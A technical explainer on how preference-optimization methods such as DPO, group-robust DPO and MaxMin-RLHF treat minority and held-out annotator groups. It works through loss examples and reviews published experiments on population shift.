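# Held-out annotator groups for testing preference optimization under population shift

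## Annotator groups, preference data and changes in the population

Preference optimization is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model toward the responses people prefer. Annotators, usually paid contractors or survey participants, supply the preference judgments. Most people who later use the model are not annotators, and any difference between the annotators and the people who use the model, or on whom researchers test it, is a population shift. To find out how much such a shift matters, researchers can hold out one annotator group, such as the respondents from one country. They keep all of that group's judgments out of the training data and then measure how well the tuned model matches the group's preferences.

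The annotators and the users can differ greatly in number. OpenAI tuned InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, on the judgments of about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). ChatGPT, the company's later chatbot, has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Its user base also keeps changing. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English, and that relative growth since 2023 has been fastest in Africa and Asia.

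### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

The raw material of preference optimization is the preference pair: a prompt with two responses, one of which an annotator or a group has marked as preferred. To learn from such pairs, developers need an assumption about how choices arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a person picks one response over another depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

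$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

A gap of 0 gives a coin flip, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, a network that outputs $r(x,y)$, to assign high probability to the choices annotators made. They then tune the language model to maximize this reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the model before this stage. The penalty is a coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Without it, the tuned model can drift to responses unlike any the reward model learned from, where the reward model's scores are unreliable, or produce only a few high-scoring answers.

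Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to drop the separate reward model. The penalized problem has an exact solution: the best policy (the language model, viewed as a rule for choosing responses) multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turning that equation around expresses the reward through the policy, as $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the tuned and reference probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only reward gaps, so the prompt term cancels, and what remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

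$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The sum runs over all $N$ preference pairs, $\beta$ is the penalty coefficient from above, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected responses. The model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives response $y$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and the reference model gives it $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The term $s(y)$ measures how far tuning has raised or lowered the log-probability of $y$. The two models are identical at the start, so every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each update then raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones, with most weight on the pairs that the model currently orders wrongly.

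The formula has no term for the annotator. In the terminology of *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), the annotator's identity is hidden context, which affects the judgment but is never given to the model as input.

### Who counts as a group

An annotator group is a set of annotators whom an experimenter treats as a unit. Experimenters can define groups by country, religion, age or a view stated in a survey, or use an algorithm to find clusters in people's choices. Some experiments replace the people with synthetic personas, which are written profiles that researchers tell a language model to adopt when it judges responses. The experimenter always chooses the grouping, even when it looks like a plain fact about the annotators.

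PRISM is a dataset in which 1,500 participants born in 75 countries rated the responses of 21 language models. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, let participants describe their religion and ethnicity in their own words, because no fixed list would fit everyone, and then sorted the answers into categories by hand. Country needs no such sorting, but it is a coarse label for preferences. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and had them choose between responses written to express traditional or secular values, and values of economic security or self-expression. Every country had a substantial share of people in each of the four combinations. A held-out group of Brazilian annotators would therefore have a wide mix of preferences,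 many of which also occur in France.

*Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) found no statistically significant association between any demographic variable and how annotators labeled posts for sexism. The strongest association, for ethnicity, had a Cramér's V of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, and gender and age stayed below 0.07. The researchers grouped annotators by labeling behavior instead, because demographic groups would have combined people who disagreed and separated people who agreed. This result comes from one labeling task and may not apply to choices between chatbot responses, but it is a good reason to check whether annotator groups differ in their preferences before holding any of them out.

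Some papers use groups that are less closely tied to demographics. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) treats groups as unobserved and infers them from the preference data with an algorithm that alternates between assigning people to clusters and refitting a reward model for each cluster. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) allows demographic groups and company teams, but also topics such as mathematics and physics. In one experiment in *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026), the six "groups" are clusters of similar prompts and responses, not groups of people. A result about groups of that sort may be sound but have little bearing on how well a model serves a particular population, such as Brazilians.

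The choice of candidate responses matters as much as the labels on the annotators. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model that generates the candidates produces only secular replies, both populations must choose among near-identical texts, and the data will not show how their preferences differ. On average, only 15% of sets of four responses sampled in the standard way contained even one that expressed traditional values. The share rose to 60% when the researchers instead prompted a model to write four responses representing diverse values. A model can therefore score well on a held-out group simply because the responses in the test pairs do not differ on the values that set that group apart.

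### What pooling does to a small group

Suppose that 90% of the judgments on some pair of responses come from group A and 10% from group B. Members of A pick the first response 80% of the time, members of B only 10% of the time. The pooled data then contain the first response as the winner in

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.73$$

of the comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to this pair alone settles on 73%, a reward gap of about 1 in favor of the first response. For group A that is 7 percentage points off. For group B it is 63 points off, and in the wrong direction. The average log loss tells the same story: compared with a model fitted to each group separately, A's loss rises from 0.50 to 0.51 and B's from 0.33 to 1.21. Collecting more data in the same proportions would change none of these numbers.

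Chakraborty and colleagues prove that, in general, minimizing the pooled loss drives the fitted preference toward the average of the group preferences, each weighted by the group's share of the feedback. They also derive a lower bound on the gap between the pooled reward parameters and those that would suit a given group. The bound is proportional to $\epsilon(1-\eta)$, where $\eta$ is the group's share and $\epsilon$ measures how far its preferences differ from everyone else's. B's error in the example has exactly this form, $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$. Once a group is small, shrinking it further barely changes the bound ($1-\eta$ goes from 0.90 to 0.99 as the share falls from 10% to 1%), so the bound then depends mainly on how distinct the group's preferences are. A small group that agrees with the majority loses nothing by pooling. They also constructed a case with movie reviews, in which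 a majority cared about positive sentiment and a minority about brevity. The model tuned on a single pooled reward wrote very positive text and ignored brevity.

With more than two responses, a single set of rewards cannot in general reproduce every averaged pairwise probability, so the "weighted average" description needs refining. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the learned rewards rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating another. Votes carry little information about how much is at stake for the voter. They illustrate this with a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are high-income and lose 1 unit of value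 from seeing the information, while the other 20% gain 10. Showing it adds $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$ units of value per user on average, but users vote against it 80 to 20, so the tuned chatbot mentions the grant less often.

Ramesh and colleagues make the hidden context explicit by adding a description of the group to the prompt, so the model can learn different answers for A and B instead of averaging them. They combine this with group-robust DPO (GR-DPO), which minimizes the loss of the worst-off training group. Chakraborty and colleagues use max-min optimization, which chooses the policy whose lowest group reward is as high as possible. Both remedies assume that the group contributed training data. If it contributed none, the model was never trained on preferences paired with that group's label.

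### Three ways a population can change

Research on distribution shift, the general problem of models meeting data unlike their training data, already had names for two of the relevant changes. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets from medicine, ecology and other fields, describe both training and test data as mixtures of domains:

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

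For preference data, $d$ is an annotator group, $P_d$ the distribution of that group's prompts, responses and choices, and $q_d$ its share.

In a mixture shift, the same groups are present and only their shares $q_d$ change. If the users in the example above were half A and half B, the first response would win $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 45\%$ of comparisons. The model tuned on the old mixture would then favor the wrong response for the population as a whole, even though neither group's preferences had changed. The two responses are tied when B's share is about 43%, and above that the population prefers the second. The experiment that Jian and Yang describe as a group-level shift is a mixture shift, since the six clusters stay the same and only their weights differ at test time. GR-DPO also addresses mixture shift. Ramesh and colleagues note that its objective amounts to guarding against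 every possible mixture of the training groups.

In a new-group shift, the test group is absent from the training data. Koh and colleagues call this domain generalization, and their examples include training a tumor detector on slides from some hospitals and testing it on slides from another. Reweighting the training groups cannot reveal the new group's preferences. Knowing that group A chooses the first response 80% of the time and group B 10% of the time does not determine the rate for group C, so a prediction for C has to rest on some resemblance between C and the groups already seen. An experiment by Kirk and colleagues illustrates how a choice made by one group can affect others, though it involved choosing among finished models, with no tuning. They let random samples of PRISM participants pick the model with the highest average rating, then measured how everyone else had rated it.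 Compared with a choice by a representative sample of 100, a choice by 100 white Americans left the US sample as a whole slightly better off but non-white participants worse off.

In the remaining case, a within-group shift, the group is known but its distribution $P_d$ has changed. Its members may bring different prompts, as when people who used a chatbot for recipes start asking it about elections, or they may judge the same responses differently than before. Jian and Yang model these two changes separately and hold the candidate responses fixed. In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) do not model groups but guard against any small change in the pairwise preference probabilities, whatever its cause. They point out that a policy may favor a response by a margin so small that a slight change reverses the order.

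These distinctions are less clear in practice. Koh and colleagues mention test domains that occur in the training data but very rarely, and a religion with a dozen members among 1,500 participants would be such a case. New groups also tend to write new prompts. In PRISM, older participants talked about elections and travel more than younger ones did, and people in every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. Kirk and colleagues also found clusters of near-identical prompts, such as those asking whether God exists, where participants from different backgrounds still rated the responses differently.

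In a leave-one-group-out test, researchers train on all groups but one, test on that one, and repeat for each group in turn. The name alone does not establish whether the test measures the effect of new group proportions, a new group, or new behavior in a known group. In an early, similar test, OpenAI's researchers split the InstructGPT labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was slightly lower on the held-out labelers (69.6%) than on the training labelers (72.4%). But all five groups came from one small pool that OpenAI had screened partly for agreement with its own researchers, so the test concerned new individuals far more than a new population. With groups split by country or religion, a larger drop could come from unfamiliar preferences, unfamiliar prompts, or both.

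## How group-robust and max-min training work, and how they were tested

Researchers usually run a leave-one-group-out test to find out whether another method serves the held-out group better than ordinary DPO on pooled data. GR-DPO and max-min optimization are natural candidates because both train for whichever group the model currently serves worst. They differ in whether the model receives the group's identity as input and in how they identify the worst-off group.

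### The worst group's loss as the objective

GR-DPO is based on group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues developed for image and text classifiers in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples, while group DRO computes the average loss for each group and minimizes the largest. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), a paper on question answering about financial rules, describes the usual result as a significant gain in worst-group accuracy with a small loss in average accuracy.

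Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO helped the worst group on new data only when they regularized more strongly than usual, for instance with a larger penalty on the network's parameters or by stopping training early. Without this, a large neural network can memorize its training data, which brings its training loss close to zero for every group. Group DRO then has nothing to correct, even if the network still makes many errors on new examples from one of the groups.

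Ramesh and colleagues carry the idea over to preference pairs. With the group named in each prompt, they compute the DPO loss separately on the $N_g$ pairs from each group $g$:

$$\mathcal{L}_g(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N_g}\sum_{\text{pairs from } g} \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)$$

GR-DPO then looks for the parameters that make the largest of these losses as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \mathcal{L}_g(\theta)$$

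This form is awkward to train on. Finding the maximum takes a pass over every group's data, and a small change in the parameters can suddenly turn a different group into the worst one. Ramesh and colleagues therefore replace the maximum over groups with a maximum over group weights $\alpha_g$, which are non-negative and sum to one:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\alpha} \; \sum_g \alpha_g\, \mathcal{L}_g(\theta)$$

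The two problems have the same solution because a weighted average of the group losses cannot exceed the largest loss, and it equals that loss when all the weight is on the worst group. The difference is that the weights can now change gradually. The new problem is a zero-sum game in which one player sets the model's parameters to lower the weighted loss and the other sets the weights to raise it. If developers tune only the model's last layer, the loss is convex in the parameters and linear in the weights, and Ramesh and colleagues show that the game then has an equilibrium.

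The earlier example shows that such a game can end at the reference model. Members of group A chose the first response 80% of the time and members of group B 10% of the time. Suppose the model has no information about who is asking, so it must use a single probability for both groups. The two losses are equal when that probability is 50%, and any move away from 50% raises one of them. Compared with the pooled model, B's loss falls from 1.21 to 0.69 and A's rises from 0.51 to 0.69. The weight on B at this point is 3/7, or about 43%, which is also the population share at which the two responses tied. But every pair has a loss of 0.69 before training starts, so the reference model already has the best worst-case loss on this pair.

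Putting the group's name in the prompt removes the conflict, and the losses can fall to 0.50 for A and 0.33 for B. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the ideal policy for each labeled prompt has the same formula whether or not the objective is robust. In principle, then, a flexible enough model with unlimited data would not need group weights. The weights matter in practice because groups share the model's parameters and training time, and because some groups supply few pairs or pairs that are hard to learn.

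The labeled example also exposes a weakness. A's loss cannot go below 0.50, because its members disagree among themselves, so the weights would drift toward A although the model already serves A as well as possible. (Using each group's excess loss in place of its raw loss would avoid this.)

### How the weights and the model take turns

The algorithm alternates between the two players. It starts with a weight for each group and a model that has already gone through supervised tuning, and repeats these steps, where $N$ is the total number of pairs:

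1. Draw a group at random, with probability $N_g/N$, and draw one preference pair from it.
2. Compute the loss on that pair, $\ell = -\log \sigma(\beta[s(y_w)-s(y_l)])$.
3. Multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_\alpha \ell N/N_g)$, where the step size $\eta_\alpha$ sets how fast the weights can change.
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
5. Change the model's parameters by $-\eta_\theta\,(N/N_g)\,\alpha_g \nabla_\theta \ell$, an ordinary gradient step scaled by the group's new weight.

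In their text, Ramesh and colleagues leave out the minus sign in the loss. This must be a slip, because without the minus sign, the weights of the groups with the highest loss would fall and the model would learn to prefer the rejected responses.

The factor $N/N_g$ corrects for group size. A group with 10% of the pairs comes up in one draw out of ten, but each of its draws counts ten times as much. Suppose A supplies 900 pairs and B supplies 100, the weights start at one half each, the step size is 0.01, and the losses are those of the pooled model. Drawing a pair from B multiplies B's weight by $\exp(0.01 \times 10 \times 1.21)$, or 1.13, while drawing one from A multiplies A's weight by 1.006. After nine draws from A and one from B, B's weight is about 52%. It keeps rising as long as B's loss is higher than A's, so the weights reflect each group's accumulated losses over training, not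 just its latest loss.

Ramesh and colleagues also bound how far the algorithm's worst-group loss can be from the best possible. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, so four times as many steps halve it. It also grows with the square root of $N/N_g$ for the smallest group. If that group supplies 1% of the pairs instead of 10%, the same guarantee takes ten times as many steps. The proof assumes a convex loss, which holds when only the last layer is tuned, but not when the whole language model is.

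Training for the worst group can harm everyone else, as A's loss in the unlabeled example shows. Ramesh and colleagues therefore offer a compromise, with a setting $\chi$ between 0 and 1 and fixed group weights $\mu_g$:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g\, \mathcal{L}_g(\theta) + \chi \max_g \mathcal{L}_g(\theta)$$

At $\chi = 0$ this is an ordinary weighted average, and at $\chi = 1$ it is GR-DPO. With five groups, equal $\mu_g$ and $\chi = 0.5$, every group keeps a weight of at least 10%, however well the model serves it. The paper leaves open how to choose $\chi$ for a given application.

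### GR-IPO and the five-country survey experiment

Memorization is a particular danger for DPO. Most preference datasets contain one judgment per pair, which looks to the model like a preference held with certainty. The DPO loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap $s(y_w)-s(y_l)$ grows, without any limit. Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces the log-sigmoid with a squared loss that has a finite target:

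$$\Big(s(y_w) - s(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

Once the gap reaches $1/(2\beta)$, widening it further does not reduce the loss. Ramesh and colleagues call the group-robust version GR-IPO. It uses the same weights and nearly the same algorithm.

The first experiments tested both methods on 300 artificial comparisons from two groups whose true rewards were defined by formulas. The baselines included ordinary DPO and IPO, as well as importance sampling, a simpler remedy that weights each pair by the inverse of its group's size. Importance sampling did almost as well as the robust methods when the groups differed only in size (20% and 80% of the data). When the groups were the same size but one was harder to learn, importance sampling had no effect, and the robust methods did clearly better. Tests of GR-DPO should therefore include importance sampling as a baseline, because otherwise the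 whole gain could come from correcting for group size.

In two of the additional setups with artificial data, GR-IPO had a lower worst-group loss than IPO but chose worse responses for the worst-off group, as measured by the true rewards. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. GR-DPO did not have this problem in those setups.

A test on real opinions used GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,554 multiple-choice survey questions that gives the share of respondents in each country who picked each answer. The test included 572 items from Nigeria, 570 from Egypt, 376 from India, 309 from China and 712 from Japan. Each item became one preference pair, with the country's most popular answer as the preferred response and a randomly chosen other answer as the rejected one. The model was Gemma-2B, a small open-weight model from Google. The prompt named the country and asked for the best response,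 and the model had to reply with a single letter.

Ramesh and colleagues first used ordinary supervised tuning to teach the model to output each country's most popular answer. They then continued training with either IPO or GR-IPO, and repeated the comparison with five random seeds. Compared with IPO, GR-IPO ended with a lower loss and a higher accuracy for the worst group, and with a smaller spread of losses between countries. As intended, it increased the weights of the two groups that had the lowest accuracy after supervised tuning. These were the second and fifth groups, which are Egypt and Japan if the numbering follows the paper's list of countries.

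The size of the improvement is harder to determine because the paper presents these results as plots, without a table. The test set was 10% of the items, or roughly 31 for China and 71 for Japan, so a single item changes China's accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Besides the group weights, the two training runs also differed in their learning rates. GR-IPO's rate was twice IPO's and was lowered when the worst group's validation loss stopped improving, whereas IPO's was lowered when the average loss did. Some of the difference in results could come from the schedule, although tuning each method separately is normal practice.

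The pairs don't show how many survey respondents chose each answer. An answer that 35% of Nigerians chose is treated as preferred in the same way as one that 90% chose, and the rejected answer may be a close second or one that hardly anybody picked. The language-model experiment compared only GR-IPO with IPO, so all the evidence for GR-DPO in this paper comes from the artificial data. All five countries were present in training, so the experiment tested balance among known groups.

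### Clustering people and helping the worst-off cluster

The method of Ramesh and colleagues requires knowing each annotator's group. MaxMin-RLHF, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, doesn't require group labels, but the data must record which judgments came from the same person. The developer chooses the number of clusters and starts with one reward model for each. An expectation-maximization algorithm then calculates the probability of each person's choices under every reward model (the product of the Bradley–Terry probabilities) and assigns the person to the model that gives the highest probability. Next, it retrains each reward model on the judgments of the people assigned to it. The algorithm repeats these two steps until the assignments stabilize.

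With the reward models in hand, the developer tunes a single policy, which gets no information about the user's group:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $u$ runs over the clusters, and the expectation is over prompts and the policy's own responses. In each round, the algorithm measures the average reward of each cluster, picks the cluster with the lowest, and updates the policy toward that cluster's reward with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. MaxMin-RLHF therefore bases each update on a single cluster, whereas GR-DPO shifts its weights gradually.

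The first test used the movie-review case, in which a 20% minority of the simulated population wanted brevity. Unlike the model tuned on a pooled reward, the MaxMin policy wrote reviews that were both positive and short. The two preferences were easy to reconcile, since a short review can also be positive.

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open-weight chat model, and three pairs of groups with differing preferences (P1, P2 and P3). Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 instead of human annotators, giving it a written preference for each group, so the results depend on how faithfully a model can imitate an annotator. Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. By the fourth round, the clustering algorithm had placed every user correctly, but users who all follow one of two written instructions are much easier to sort than people with mixed and changeable tastes.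 The test users were new individuals who followed the same instructions as the training users, so the experiment did not test a new group.

Chakraborty and colleagues then measured how a single reward model copes as one group becomes rarer, using the P1 groups:

| Majority to minority ratio | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Accuracy, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
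| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 |

At a ratio of 10:1, the model ranks the minority's pairs less accurately than chance. Most of the drop has already occurred at 2:1, where the minority still makes up a third of the users. The majority's accuracy improves by only about 5 points. The last column is the unweighted average of the two groups. If the test users had been split in the same ratio as the training users, overall accuracy at 10:1 would have been 0.69, almost the same as at 1:1, which would have hidden the drop in the minority's accuracy.

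For the tuned policies, the measure was how often GPT-4, acting as judge for a group, preferred the tuned model's answer to that of the original Tulu2-7B. In each pair, group B is the minority, and all numbers are percentages:

| Training | P1A | P1B | P2A | P2B | P3A | P3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
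| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.8 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 51.7 | 55.6 | 48.9 |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.8 | 48.0 | 52.1 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 46.7 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

Compared with the 10:1 model, MaxMin-RLHF raises the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points in all three pairs, without lowering the majority's. The agreement across pairs gives this result some support, which matters because each win rate in the table is imprecise. Each is based on 50 prompts, and at that sample size a win rate of 55% has a 95% confidence interval from about 41% to 69%.

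The comparison with the 10:1 model also favors MaxMin-RLHF because, as the paper describes the setup, the clustering ran on 60 users split evenly between the two groups. The fair comparison is with the single reward model trained at 1:1, and the minority's gains over that model are 8, 2 and 3 points, well within the error. The experiment provides good evidence that a single reward model trained on lopsided data fails the minority, but it does not establish that max-min training on equally lopsided data would have done better.

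### MaxMin-RLHF with a shrinking minority

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) recreated the movie-review experiment and gradually lowered the minority's share of the data. They did not compare MaxMin-RLHF with training on a single reward model. MaxMin-RLHF served the minority worse as its share shrank, and the two groups came close to parity only when the minority made up at least about 20% of the data.

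The cause is that MaxMin-RLHF learns a separate reward model for each group, using only that group's data. The error bound for the reward shrinks with the square root of the group's number of pairs, so a minority with 1% of the pairs has a bound ten times wider than a model that could learn from the entire dataset. The max-min step then gives extra weight to a reward that may be wrong, and this weight cannot make up for the missing information about the group.

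Mukherjee and colleagues proposed a remedy that assumes all groups care about the same few traits but weigh them differently. Their reward model learns the traits from everybody's data and needs the small group's data only to learn that group's weights. They tested it on reviews in which the majority valued brevity and the minority valued both brevity and positive sentiment. With a minority share of 1%, the minority's average score was 0.687 with their method and 0.590 with MaxMin-RLHF. With a share of 20%, the scores were 0.725 and 0.673. A policy trained on the true scores reached 0.808.

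In a second test, on grade-school mathematics problems, the majority group rewarded short correct answers and the minority group rewarded elaborate step-by-step ones. The shared model scored clearly higher when the minority's share was 10% or less, but MaxMin-RLHF scored higher at 15% (0.317 against 0.277) and at 20% (0.296 against 0.270). MaxMin-RLHF's score also fell from 0.239 at a share of 1% to 0.137 at 5%. More minority data should not have hurt the minority, so the results probably vary between training runs by more than the reported margins of about 0.003 suggest. In both tests the groups were scoring formulas, not people, and the researchers had built a common trait into them. The tests therefore don't show whether real groups share enough for the remedy to work.

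### Regret in place of reward

The max-min objective compares rewards across groups, but preference data do not support such comparisons. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization With Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that adding a constant to all of a group's rewards for a prompt leaves its choices unchanged, because the Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences between rewards. But adding the constant can change which group looks worst off.

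In the example with groups A and B, A's choices imply that the first response is worth 1.39 more than the second, and B's imply that the second is worth 2.20 more than the first. If each group's less preferred response counts as zero, max-min optimization (leaving the KL penalty aside) picks the first response 61% of the time. If each group's two rewards average zero instead, the same data lead it to pick the first response 50% of the time. GR-DPO avoids this problem because its losses contain only the gaps between rewards.

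Setting every group's lowest reward to zero would give the groups a common zero point, but Chidambaram and colleagues show that max-min optimization can still select a poor response. Suppose one user values three responses at 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and another values them at 0, 10 and 1. Max-min optimization selects the third response because its lowest reward is 0.02, compared with 0.01 for the second. Choosing the third response over the second raises the first user's reward by only 0.01 and lowers the other user's by 9.

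They propose to minimize the largest regret. A group's regret is the reward it would get from a policy made for it alone, minus the reward it gets from the policy that everyone shares:

$$\min_\pi \; \max_u \; \big[R_u(\pi_u^*) - R_u(\pi)\big]$$

Any constant added to a group's rewards cancels out in the subtraction. In the case with three responses, the rule selects the second, where the largest regret is 0.01. For groups A and B, it picks the first response 39% of the time, which favors B because B's preference is stronger.

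The first part of the method, EM-DPO, finds the groups much as MaxMin-RLHF does, but it gives each person a probability of belonging to each cluster. If someone is estimated to be 70% likely to belong to one cluster and 30% likely to belong to another, their pairs enter the DPO loss of the first cluster's policy with weight 0.7 and that of the second with weight 0.3. The second part, MinMax-DPO, mixes the resulting policies, one per cluster, in the proportions that minimize the largest regret. It needs no reward model, because the log-ratio between a tuned policy and the reference policy measures reward up to a scale factor and a constant for each prompt.

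In their 2024 version, Chidambaram and colleagues tested the method only in a small simulation without a language model. They generated 200 annotators from three groups, with expected shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. Each group strongly preferred a different one of three options. The algorithm recovered the actual group shares, and the final policy had equal regret for all groups, whereas ordinary DPO served only the largest group. But the equal-regret policy mixed the three group policies in nearly equal parts, so it chose each option about a third of the time, as the untrained reference policy did. As in the two-group example, when groups want incompatible things and the model cannot tell the groups apart, protecting the worst-off group can remove most of the benefit of training.

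Finding hidden groups also requires detailed preference data. If each annotator judges only one pair and the votes split evenly, the population could be two groups with opposite preferences or people with no preference, and no algorithm can tell which. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of the field, reports that Chidambaram and colleagues have since argued that pairwise comparisons alone can be insufficient when groups are unobserved, and that annotators should give richer feedback, such as judgments over three responses.

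### Tests of group weighting in 2026

Newer work has examined parts of these methods in other settings but has not rerun the five-country experiment. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applied group DRO to mathematics problems, treating sets of problems as groups. With standard reinforcement learning, the model solved 33.9% of the worst group's problems on the first try. Group DRO raised this to 37.7%, but its weights became concentrated on about 12 groups because noisy loss estimates made some groups look worse than they were. A version that corrected for this noise spread its weights over about 24 groups and reached 39.6%. GR-DPO updates a group's weight after every pair, so noise could distort its weights too, especially when groups are small.

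*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) studied ordinary DPO on opinion questions, with the same training budget for each group. For every group, the tuned model matched the group's most common answer more often than before, but the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups widened on all five dimensions the study used to divide people. Equal training budgets did not produce equal results, which is the problem group weights are meant to correct. The worst-served groups still gained, so a wider gap does not by itself mean that training harmed anyone.

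Jian and Yang came closest to retesting GR-DPO when they tested a version of their own method that protects only against changes in group proportions and has GR-DPO as a special case. They trained two small models and then changed the proportions of their six text clusters. Compared with ordinary DPO, this version raised accuracy on the worst cluster from 76.2% to 76.8% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and left it at 83.4% for LLaMA-3.2-1B. This is not a meaningful improvement, but the test used clusters of similar texts rather than groups of people, and preferences need not differ between such clusters. Ramesh and colleagues had cautioned that their method, GR-DPO, offers no significant advantage when groups are equal in size and about equally hard to learn.

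## What robustness over known groups implies for an absent group

All the tests of GR-DPO and MaxMin-RLHF described so far used groups that had contributed training data. A leave-one-group-out test evaluates the model on a group that contributed none. GR-DPO has no guarantee for such a group. Training with it can help or harm the group compared with ordinary DPO, and the training data alone are not enough to predict which.

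### The populations GR-DPO guards against

A robust method guards against a set of possible populations, called its ambiguity set. For GR-DPO with $K$ training groups, this set is

$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{ \sum_{g=1}^{K} \alpha_g P_g \;:\; \alpha_g \ge 0,\ \sum_{g} \alpha_g = 1 \Big\}$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of group $g$'s prompts, responses and choices. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, draw such a set as a geometric figure with the groups at its corners. Two groups give a line segment and three give a triangle. The training population is one point in the figure.

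Robustness over the training groups guarantees that no mixture of them has a higher loss than the worst group. This covers every mixture shift, even one that leaves only the smallest training group. A new-group shift usually produces a population that is not a mixture of the training groups, and the guarantee puts no limit on the loss for such a population.

### An example with two training groups

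Suppose two equally large groups choose between the same two responses. Members of one group pick the first response 90% of the time, and members of the other pick it 60% of the time. The model does not know who is asking, so it has a single probability $q$ for the first response. A group that picks the first response at rate $p$ then has the loss

$$L(p,q) = -p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

Pooled training settles on the average rate, $q = 0.75$. Robust training settles on $q = 0.6$, because the 60% group has the higher loss at any $q$ above one half, and its loss is lowest at its own rate. The table adds two groups that neither method saw:

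| Group's rate for the first response | Loss after pooled training ($q=0.75$) | Loss after robust training ($q=0.6$) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (training) | 0.398 | 0.551 |
| 60% (training) | 0.727 | 0.673 |
| 20% (held out) | 1.167 | 0.835 |
| 95% (held out) | 0.343 | 0.531 |

Robust training lowers the worst training loss from 0.727 to 0.673. It also helps the held-out 20% group and harms the held-out 95% group.

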